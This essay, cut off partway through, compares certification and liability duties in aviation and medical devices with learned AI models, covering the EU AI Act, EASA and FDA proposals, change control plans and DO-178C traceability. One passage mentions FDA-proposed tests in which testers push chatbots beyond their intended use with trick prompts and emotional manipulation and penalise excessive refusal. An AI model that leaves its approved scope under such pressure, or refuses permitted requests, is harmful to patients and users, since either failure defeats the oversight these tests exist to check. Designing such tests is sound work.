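# How transparency and human-oversight requirements transfer from safety-critical certification to AI systems

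## Certification, product liability and learned models: the background

Certification is a finding by a regulator or an authorised body, made before anyone uses a product, that the product meets stated safety requirements. An airliner needs it before carrying passengers, and a pacemaker needs it before a surgeon implants it. Product liability law applies after a defective product has harmed someone, and lets the people harmed make the manufacturer pay. Both push manufacturers towards transparency, which means disclosing how the product works, what it is for and where it fails. Both also rely on human oversight, which means that competent people stay in charge of the product while it runs.

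Legislators and regulators now want these duties to cover artificial intelligence, especially software that has learned its behaviour from data. It is not obvious that they can, because a duty to explain a design assumes that somebody can explain it, and nobody can fully explain most modern AI systems. Only some of the duties still work without a full explanation, so it is necessary to know what each was originally for.

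### Three regimes

An aircraft maker applies for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than an individual aircraft. The regulator (the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, in Europe) decides which rules apply, examines the maker's analyses and tests, and issues the certificate once the maker has shown compliance. Engineers assess what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or, often worse, gave a wrong output without warning. They grade the severity on a five-step scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the grade determines how rigorously the maker must develop the software behind that function. The requirements are strictest for software that could cause a crash, for example by showing a false altitude, and almost absent for software that plays films in the seat backs.

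EASA wants to keep this scaling for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. An AI tool may not need its own approval if somebody independently verifies everything it produces, but it needs its own approval if people act on its output unchecked in safety-related work.

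Medical devices also need approval before use, and the route depends on their risk class. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration runs three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Once the agency grants a De Novo request, later devices can use that device as their point of comparison. Premarket approval, for the highest risk class, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical studies. Most AI-enabled devices on the US market came through 510(k), probably in part because a maker can show that a model finds as many lesions as its predecessor without explaining how it finds them.

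The European Union has no central device agency of this kind. Makers certify most of the lowest-risk devices themselves. For higher-risk devices, a notified body reviews the maker's documentation and quality system. This is usually a private organisation that a national authority has designated for the task.

Product liability law involves no advance approval. An injured person has to prove in court that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Disclosure comes late, when a court orders the manufacturer to hand over design records and expert witnesses argue about what they mean. Still, a manufacturer that expects lawsuits has good reason to keep records and write clear warnings beforehand. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

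All of this law developed around products that people designed part by part. An engineer knows why a valve opens at a certain pressure or why a line of code compares two numbers, or at least a document records the reason. Certifiers collect these reasons before the product goes into use, and litigants uncover them afterwards.

### Learned models and opacity

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. Suppose an aircraft needs an alarm for sinking too fast near the ground. A programmer could write a rule that sounds the alarm when the aircraft is below 300 metres and descending faster than 8 metres a second. Both numbers would have a basis, perhaps the time a pilot needs to react, and a certification engineer could ask to see the calculation.

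The learned version starts from several thousand recorded approaches, each of which an instructor has labelled "alarm" or "no alarm". An engineer picks a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and a fitting procedure changes those numbers in small steps until the formula agrees with the labels as closely as the procedure can manage. With *h* for height in hundreds of metres and *s* for sink rate in metres per second, the outcome might be:

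- *u* = 0.8*s* − 1.7*h* − 1.1, or zero if that comes out negative
- *v* = 0.3*s* + 0.9*h* − 4.2, or zero if that comes out negative
- score = 1.4*u* − 0.6*v* − 0.5, and the alarm sounds if the score is above zero

At 200 metres and 10 metres a second, *u* is 3.5 and *v* is 0.6, so the score is 4.04 and the alarm sounds. At the same height and 5 metres a second, *u* and *v* are both zero, so the score is −0.5 and the alarm does not sound. All nine parameters are visible, but the model includes *v* and uses 1.7 rather than 1.5 only because these values fitted the labels, not because anyone derived them from a reaction time.

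A model is opaque when a person can read all its parameters and still not learn from them why it produces its outputs. The nine-number alarm is barely opaque in practice, because an engineer can plot its output for every combination of height and sink rate. A network that finds a runway in a camera image may take in hundreds of thousands of pixel values and have millions of parameters, so nobody can plot its output for every possible image.

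Opacity is easy to confuse with secrecy. A manufacturer can end the secrecy of its source code by disclosing it, but a learned model remains opaque even after the manufacturer discloses its parameters. A manufacturer can therefore comply fully with a duty that requires only disclosure, and the regulator may still not understand the model.

Opacity is also different from randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, written by the engineers drafting aviation's standard for machine learning, says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" (EUROCAE is the European standards body for aviation equipment). This description seems wrong for many of the models that aviation is considering. Once its parameters are fixed after training, the alarm above gives the same score for the same inputs every time. With a large network, though, nobody knows in advance what the score will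 be for inputs that nobody has tried. Some systems do add randomness. Language models, for example, usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. A maker can often switch that off, but the model remains just as opaque.

In conventional development, engineers split a requirement on the whole system into smaller requirements until each one corresponds to a piece of code. With a learned model, certification loses this chain of reasons. EASA acknowledges that this method may not fully describe a learned model's behaviour, and adds that the behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. The American standards body SAE International had started from the same premise in its 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which set out to explain how and why engineers cannot reliably use the existing aviation standards for AI.

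### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the statute that most directly applies product-safety duties to AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and phases in its obligations over several years. The heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems. Chapter III, Section 2 requires their makers to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping, inform users of capabilities and limits, design for human oversight (Article 14), and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Aircraft suppliers and device makers already do much of this under other names. Makers of general-purpose models, which are supplied for many tasks not listed in advance, have had separate obligations since August 2025.

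A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product under one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the term "safety component". It now means a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A feature that only adds convenience or tunes performance no longer counts, unless its failure could hurt someone.

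Annex I has two sections, and how the Act applies to a product depends almost entirely on which section lists the law covering that product.

Medical devices are in Section A, so their makers must satisfy both the Act and the EU device regulations. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI-enabled devices are automatically high-risk because they need a notified body's review under the device regulations, and that only a narrow group of self-certified devices may escape this classification. Industry associations lobbied against this double regime during the 2026 negotiations, and the European Parliament proposed moving devices to Section B, but the final compromise kept them in Section A. The compromise does require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where an AI Act requirement can be dropped because a Section A law already protects people equally well. A separate Commission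 proposal of December 2025 would make the device regulations the primary framework, so the double regime may be temporary.

Aviation is in Section B, so almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly to an aircraft or its parts. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's civil aviation regulation to require the Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 108 did not cover some of the Commission's rule-making powers, so the 2026 law added the same paragraph to seven more articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary, sets out these additions in full.

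"Take into account" is a weak obligation. The same 2026 law moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to make the machinery rules reflect the AI Act's requirements, with effect by 2 August 2028. Aviation has the weaker wording and no deadline; a recital states only that sectoral laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". EASA therefore has considerable room to decide which of the Act's duties make sense for an aircraft, and in what form.

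The amending law also postponed the compliance dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028, which the law firm Cooley counts as a twelve-month deferral. Legislators postponed the dates because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament both insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates give makers certainty, but if the standards are delayed again, the duties will apply before anyone has agreed how to show compliance.

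The requirements that start on 2 August 2028 apply directly to device makers but not to makers of Section B products, such as aircraft. Products already on sale are also exempt. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Makers of learned models tend to retrain them often, so some could lose the exemption sooner than the maker of a mechanical product would.

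### Where aviation rulemaking stands

The Act leaves aviation to its own regulator, EASA, whose detailed rules for AI were all still in draft at the start of December 2026.

EASA classifies AI by its relation to the human user. Level 0 covers background processing of information with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems cooperate with one, taking some decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, advanced automation, people may have little or no chance to intervene while the system runs. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications on ethics, human factors and AI assurance for Levels 1 and 2. These include "learning assurance", which EASA substitutes for the conventional development process when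 a model learns from data. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

NPA 2025-07 is generic by design. A second proposal is meant to write its specifications into the rules for particular fields of aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gave 2026 as the year for it. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled work on AI trustworthiness for the first and fourth quarters. EASA does not seem to have published the proposal. In September, Ryan described it as still to come, and the ten newest entries on EASA's public consultation list, which at the start of December went back to mid-July, included nothing on AI. EASA sometimes consults a selected group instead of the public, so a draft may be circulating privately.

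Meanwhile, the agency's technical work has advanced further than its rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which is guidance and not a regulation, and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

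The industry standard is late as well. EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and it will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to develop aviation equipment that contains machine learning, and regulators an agreed way to judge it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and does not expect the companion reports on use cases and supporting information until mid-2027.

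A company that wants to certify a learned component in Europe today has to agree terms with EASA project by project, based on drafts. The drafts are good evidence of what EASA thinks it can reasonably ask for, but much weaker evidence that the requested material will be enough, since few applicants have yet had to produce it for a component that affects safety.

### When a duty transfers

A duty transfers to an AI system when the duty's purpose still applies and the evidence it relies on can still be produced. Checking a duty against both conditions gives one of three results.

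The requirement to state a product's intended use may carry over to AI systems unchanged. The maker of a model that detects fractures in wrist X-rays can state which patients, images and users the product is for, just as the maker of a thermometer can.

Traceability may carry over to learned models only with a new kind of evidence. Regulators want to know that a learned model, like any other software, does what its requirements demand and nothing else. But a learned value such as the 1.7 in the sink-rate alarm can't be traced to any requirement, so the manufacturer has to argue from the training data and the learning process instead.

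It may also lose its basis. For the most critical aviation software, testers must show that their tests have exercised every line and every branch of the code. The two inputs worked through above already do that for the alarm, because between them they make *u* and *v* each take both positive and zero values, and make the alarm both sound and stay silent. Full coverage of the code therefore shows almost nothing about how the alarm behaves at other heights and speeds.

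The result can depend on the model as well as on the duty. The maker of the wrist X-ray product can write down the product's purpose, which is almost by definition impossible for a general-purpose model.

In the third result, a duty has lost its basis because the evidence the law has always demanded no longer shows whether the product is safe. This does not excuse the maker, because the regulator still needs to know this. Until something else shows that the product is safe, the regulator has a reason to refuse approval, which may well be the right answer for the most dangerous functions, or to limit the product to uses where a failure would do little harm. But the regulator has no reason to keep collecting the old paperwork as though it still settled the question.

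## What is approved: intended use, operating conditions and version

An approval covers one version of a product, for a stated use, under stated conditions. If any of these changes, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply. A regulator that has approved a pump for giving saline to adults knows very little about whether the same pump can safely give insulin to newborns.

Makers of conventional products rarely struggle to define what is being approved. Such a product does only a few things, engineers can use physics to predict how it behaves between the conditions they tested, and it stays the same until it wears out or somebody changes it. A learned model may lack one or more of these properties.

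### Intended use

Under American law, a device's intended use depends on the maker's objective intent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from the device's labelling, advertising and design, and from how the maker sells it. The FDA does not find a new intended use merely because the maker knows that doctors use an approved device that way. The AI Act uses the term "intended purpose", which it defines as the use that the maker intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the maker describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

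Aviation uses the term "intended function". The equipment rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require every system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects those rules to be adequate for learned models that stay fixed in service. The aviation term leaves a supplier less freedom than the other two, because a component's function depends on what the rest of the aircraft requires of it and so has to be specific.

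The stated use determines what testers must check and what counts as a mistake. If the wrist X-ray product is for adults only, for example, nobody has to test it on children. None of this requires anyone to explain the model. The stated use also determines what the FDA compares the product with. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI, provided that the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

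Even a very broad model can pass regulatory review if its maker turns it into narrow products. The radiology company Aidoc has a foundation model, a large model trained once and then adapted to many tasks. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a survey by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, the model first reached the market in December 2024 inside a tool that flags rib fractures for urgent reading. A clearance for aortic dissection came next, and tools covering up to 11 conditions in one workflow followed in early 2026. The FDA cleared each tool for its own task and never had to decide what the underlying model was for. The duty to state an intended use therefore carries over unchanged to learned models when they are sold as narrow products.

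### A chatbot that answers medical questions

Suppose a company offers a chatbot built on a large language model, and people ask it about rashes, chest pain and drug doses. The company has to decide what to state as the chatbot's intended use.

A chatbot's maker can decline to state any medical use. Commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's remit as of September 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, but people still ask them for medical help. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 about a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. Companies have a strong incentive to stay outside the FDA's reach. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A duty that depends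 so heavily on the maker's own claims protects users least when the maker claims as little as possible.

The company could instead state a broad use, such as "answers medical questions", but this gives a tester almost no guidance. Good answers about rashes are poor evidence of good answers about chest pain, and the FDA acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. The use can also change within one conversation, as when a patient asks what beta blockers are and the chatbot ends up telling them to stop taking theirs. The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which for a chatbot covers nearly anything a person might type.

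The remaining choice is to narrow the product to a use that somebody can test. UpDoc, a small digital health company, did this with an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits the app to adults with type 2 diabetes and to instructions based on an insulin plan that a healthcare provider has specified. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

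It is unclear whether the FDA counts this as a generative AI device. UpDoc bills the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Nine months after the clearance, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices. These statements could both be true if the agency classifies the app by its dose calculation and treats the language model as part of the interface, though this is a guess. Such a classification would be slightly troubling, because a patient could still be harmed if the language model misstated a correct dose.

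### The FDA's approach to generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss how to oversee generative AI devices throughout their life cycle. In November 2025 it discussed digital mental health devices, and experts raised concerns about people relying on unregulated chatbots for support. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, warning that it is not guidance and proposes no policy.

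Formal rules for generative AI medical devices may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years after that, as the law firm Covington recounts in its alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The new discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

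The FDA suggests grading each function of a device on two scales. The first runs from giving information to directing the user to act, then acting under supervision, then acting alone. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats some of the agency's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to hospital ranks high, although both outputs are only text. The agency would give an output's substance more weight than its phrasing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law-firm commentary, gives the example of a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer, which may not stop an output from counting as an instruction.

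Covington objects that the scales do not define which functions count as medical devices or how a position on the scales relates to the existing risk classes. The missing definition of a device matters more for the company with the chatbot.

A more promising idea is to test whether a chatbot stays within its intended use, so that intended use is partly a matter of measured behaviour as well as the label's wording. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can be talked into going beyond its purpose, for example by giving advice on chemotherapy, so its maker has to build in limits and show that they hold. Innolitics reports that one of the FDA's ten proposed groups of tests covers "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". Testers would try trick prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that wander off the subject. They would also mark the device down for refusing too much.

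The FDA is considering a way to test everything inside the limits that is modelled on how doctors are examined, without testing every possible case. The maker would first run the finished device through benchmark tests of knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options for this second step, from running past patients' data through the device, to "shadow deployment" in a working clinic where its outputs do not affect care, to a full prospective study.

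The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. We can rely on a medical exam because a person who understands one case can usually handle similar ones, and because newly qualified doctors work under supervision for years. It is much less clear how well a language model's success on one set of questions predicts its success on similar ones.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device with such varied outputs. Design inputs are written statements of what the device has to do, and the maker derives its pass marks from them, so this gap comes before any testing. This seems right, since a maker has to be able to say what a product is for before it can say what the product must do.

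The FDA's proposals apply to the finished device and not to the foundation model alone, so a general-purpose model would still have no route to approval as such. The AI Act has a similar effect because, under Article 25, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on its maker's duties for that purpose. A hospital that sets up an ordinary chatbot to triage emergency patients therefore has to state the purpose that the chatbot's developer never stated. The duty to state an intended use does not transfer to a general-purpose model, and the only substitute in either regime so far is to make someone narrow the model to a specific use.

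A few generative products reach American patients without prior approval. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The agency has also given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools, including Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, press release, November 2026). Breakthrough status gives a maker closer contact with the agency during development, but it is not a clearance.

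### Operating conditions

Even a narrowly defined use does not specify where and when the product can perform it. For a learned component, aviation engineers specify this in an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component should work. The idea became familiar through automated driving. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 lists the operational design domain among the new concepts for data-driven AI. One of the paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean.

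An invented domain for a camera that finds runways might look like this:

| Parameter | Stated range | Groups for sorting the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day and night, with runway lights on after dusk | Bright day, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 5 km | Clear, haze, rain, snow on the ground |
| Approach angle | 2.5 to 4 degrees | Shallow, normal, steep |
| Runway markings | Painted centre line and threshold | Fresh, worn, partly covered |

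The four parameters give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Suppose the maker has 100,000 training images, of which 5,000 show snow on the ground and 5,000 show worn markings. If all the snow images come from two well-kept airports in Norway, none of the images show both conditions. The maker can truthfully report that its data cover the full range of every parameter, even though the model was not trained on a combination that is common at small airports in winter.

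Chance alone can also leave such gaps. If low sun, snow, a steep approach and worn markings each appear independently in 5% of the images, all four appear together in about one image in 160,000. The collection more likely than not contains no such image. A realistic domain has more parameters, and twelve parameters divided into four groups each give nearly 17 million combinations.

A conventional component such as a landing-gear actuator has to work under just as many combinations of conditions, including temperature, load, voltage and wear, and nobody tests them all. But engineers understand the actuator well enough to identify the worst combination, probably cold oil, low voltage and a heavy load, and passing a test there is good evidence that it will work in milder conditions. Nobody knows the worst combination for the runway model. It could be snow with low sun, or something that looks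 harmless to a person.

A maker can count the images for each combination of conditions and fill the gaps by flying more approaches, or by generating artificial images if it can show that they resemble real ones closely enough. It can also exclude a combination from the domain, so that the approval covers snow and worn markings but not both at once. These steps do not help with a parameter that the engineers did not think to list, such as tyre rubber on the touchdown zone or a taxiway parallel to the runway.

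The same problem occurs in medicine, where the operating conditions include the patients and the scanners. The FDA draft guidance recommends evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The FAA gives the example of a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others, and expects the designer to show that it works across the whole pilot community. A manufacturer that checks a device's performance for women and for older people separately may still have almost no data on older women.

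The duty to state operating conditions carries over to learned models, but it requires a new kind of evidence. A list of ranges used to be nearly enough, because engineers could use physics to predict behavior between the test points. For a learned model, the maker also has to show which combinations of conditions the model's data contain.

### Learned and learning AI

Approval of a version assumes that the version does not change. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service and then stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. If the sink-rate alarm kept learning in service, the 1.7 in its formula might become 1.6, and two aircraft of the same type might have different alarms.

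For learned AI, the FAA expects the maker to provide assurance before use and again for each new version. This limits how often the maker can update the system, even if every flight yields useful data. Otherwise, the ordinary duty to keep each product matching its approved design works well for learned AI. It may work even better than for machinery, since parameters do not wear out and the maker can check automatically that every aircraft carries an identical copy.

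AI that keeps learning in operation produces new versions continuously, so nobody can fulfill the duty to qualify each one. The FAA therefore concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic that may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Until that research succeeds, a regulator has good reason to require that models not change in flight.

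### Changes approved in advance

Most makers want something in between, a model that stays fixed in use but gets better every few months. For medical devices in the United States, the mechanism is the predetermined change control plan. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. It issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) sets out the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. For the wrist X-ray product, with invented figures, the process could run as follows:

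1. The maker describes the changes it plans. It wants to retrain the model so that it also works with two named X-ray machines.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the new data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The retrained model must find at least 92% of fractures and correctly clear at least 88% of healthy wrists, on images that the developers did not use in training.
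3. It assesses the impact on safety and effectiveness, including the risk that the model gets worse on the old machines.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and clears both.
5. Months later the maker retrains the model and runs the tests. If the model passes, the maker updates the labelling and releases the new version without another application. If the model finds only 91% of fractures, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

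Extending the product to children would fall outside this plan. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that can look like fractures on an X-ray, so the existing evidence is of little use for judging its accuracy in children, and the maker would need a new submission. Under its FDA clearance letter, UpDoc likewise needs a new notification for a major change in intended use, but not for a change consistent with its cleared plan.

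The plan lets the model's parameters change but fixes its use, the test and the pass mark. This is a sensible substitute for freezing the version, but a model that is not good enough can still pass by luck, especially if the maker can try repeatedly. A retrained model that really finds only 90% of fractures has about a 14% chance of reaching the 92% pass mark on a test with 300 fractures. If a maker produces ten such models and tests each on a fresh set of 300 fractures, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 79%. If it reuses the same images, its developers can gradually fit the model to the test. A sound protocol therefore limits the number of attempts as well as setting the pass mark.

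Generative devices fit these plans badly. Hall Render notes that their makers may find it hard to specify changes in advance, and that the changes can involve the prompts, safety filters or documents the system looks up, as well as the model. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering controls that range from a record in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before each change.

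The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. Under both regimes, the maker could retrain the system for two more X-ray machines without a new review if it had planned the change properly, but an unplanned extension to children would need one.

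The US and Europe differ mainly in who reviews the plan for future changes. The FDA reviews every predetermined change control plan itself. In Europe, a notified body reviews the plan for most AI medical devices, but for most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring software, the maker carries out its own conformity assessment. The maker can then also decide whether its plan covered a change it wants to make.

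### How an approval goes out of date

Even if a manufacturer freezes a model, the hospital or airport where it is used can still change. The model's inputs can then gradually stop resembling its training data, which engineers call data drift. For example, if an airport replaces its halogen runway lights with LEDs, the lights look different to the camera.

Drift can matter even when the model performs exactly as well as it did in testing. The wrist model finds 92% of fractures and correctly clears 88% of healthy wrists. In an emergency department where 30% of the X-rayed wrists have a fracture, about 77% of its alarms are correct. If the department later starts to X-ray every sore wrist and only 5% have a fracture, about 29% of its alarms are correct, even though the version, the stated use and both accuracy figures have not changed.

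Regulation does not handle this well, because its checks mostly begin when the maker does something. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. The FDA has been looking for better methods, and in September 2025 it asked for practical experience of measuring how AI devices perform in real use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FAA would deal with departures from the original operating conditions through its existing programme for aircraft in service, as it does for any other system. That seems adequate if someone notices the departure, but some departures, such as a change of light bulbs, are easy to miss.

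An approval can also go stale because a supplier changes the model. Many generative products do not contain their language model. They send text to a model on a supplier's computers and display what comes back. If the supplier updates that model overnight, the approved product behaves differently in the morning, although its maker has not touched it. The FDA asks in its discussion paper how makers should detect and evaluate such changes, and Covington mention contracts and technical controls as possible answers. (Who pays if an update injures someone is a matter for product liability law.)

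A maker can ask the supplier for a fixed version, which works until the supplier retires it. The maker can also rerun test questions every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, though this only catches changes that affect the answers to those questions. Running a private copy of a model with downloadable parameters is the most reliable solution. The maker then controls the version again, and the ordinary duty applies.

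The FDA has also raised the possibility of a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Participation may be low, since the agency recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

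Because these products are so hard to specify, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch measures only one version and one population, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

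The exchange is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly, as with advice on a mild rash. It is much harder to defend for chest pain, because if the device's advice wrongly keeps a patient at home, the patient may die before monitoring detects the fault, and the clinic that reviews the device's answers may never learn what happened.

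## Tracing requirements to code and ruling out unintended behaviour

Once a maker has stated what a product is for, the certifier wants evidence that its software does that and nothing else. Ruling out other behaviour is harder, because testers can check that an alarm sounds when it should but can't write a test for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Aviation certifiers therefore require the maker to trace every piece of the software back to a requirement.

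The standard DO-178C sets out the method. The American body RTCA published it in 2011, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. Both the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show that airborne software complies with their rules.

### From requirement to code

DO-178C has five assurance levels, one for each step of the severity scale.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
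|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement, and every decision both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No minimum |

For the rule-based version of the sink-rate alarm, engineers start from the aircraft's need for a warning when it sinks too fast near the ground. They turn this into high-level requirements for the software. The alarm must sound below 300 metres if the sink rate exceeds 8 metres a second, and also whenever the pilot presses a test button. Engineers then write low-level requirements that specify details such as how often to read the height and what to do if a reading is missing, so that a programmer can write code directly from them. Testers base their tests on the requirements rather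 than the code, because tests based on the code could pass even if the code didn't meet the requirements.

The maker records the links between all these items, so that every requirement can be traced to code and a test, and every piece of code can be traced back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A these links run from system requirements to source code, and that code with no requirement counts against the maker even if it works correctly.

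### Structural coverage

The documented links between requirements and code can be wrong, so testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. The level A measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

The alarm sounds if "(A and B) or C" is true, where A means "below 300 metres", B means "sinking faster than 8 metres a second" and C means "test button pressed". Three true-or-false conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

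| Test | A | B | C | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | False | True | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests rather than 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

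Four tests do not catch every mistake. If the programmer had written "(A or C) and B", all four would still pass, although the test button would do nothing on a parked aircraft. A test written from the button's requirement would probably find this. Coverage measures how thorough the requirement-based tests were, but it can't replace them.

Its main value is that it reveals gaps. Suppose a programmer added a condition that silences the alarm once the landing gear is down, but the requirements for the alarm do not mention landing gear. The testers may then run every test with the gear up, and every test passes. These tests run the line and make the decision come out both true and false, which satisfies level B. Level A coverage reveals the gap because no pair of tests shows the landing gear changing the outcome. The maker then has to add a missing test, add a missing requirement, or remove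 the unrequired code.

### The argument and where a neural network breaks it

DO-178C does not state its case against unintended functions as a single argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The high-level requirements describe everything that the software should do.
2. The low-level requirements add up to the high-level ones and ask for nothing more.
3. Every piece of code implements a low-level requirement, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading both.
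4. The software passes tests written from the requirements.
5. Those tests exercise all of the code.
6. Code that works on both sides of each decision also works for the values in between.

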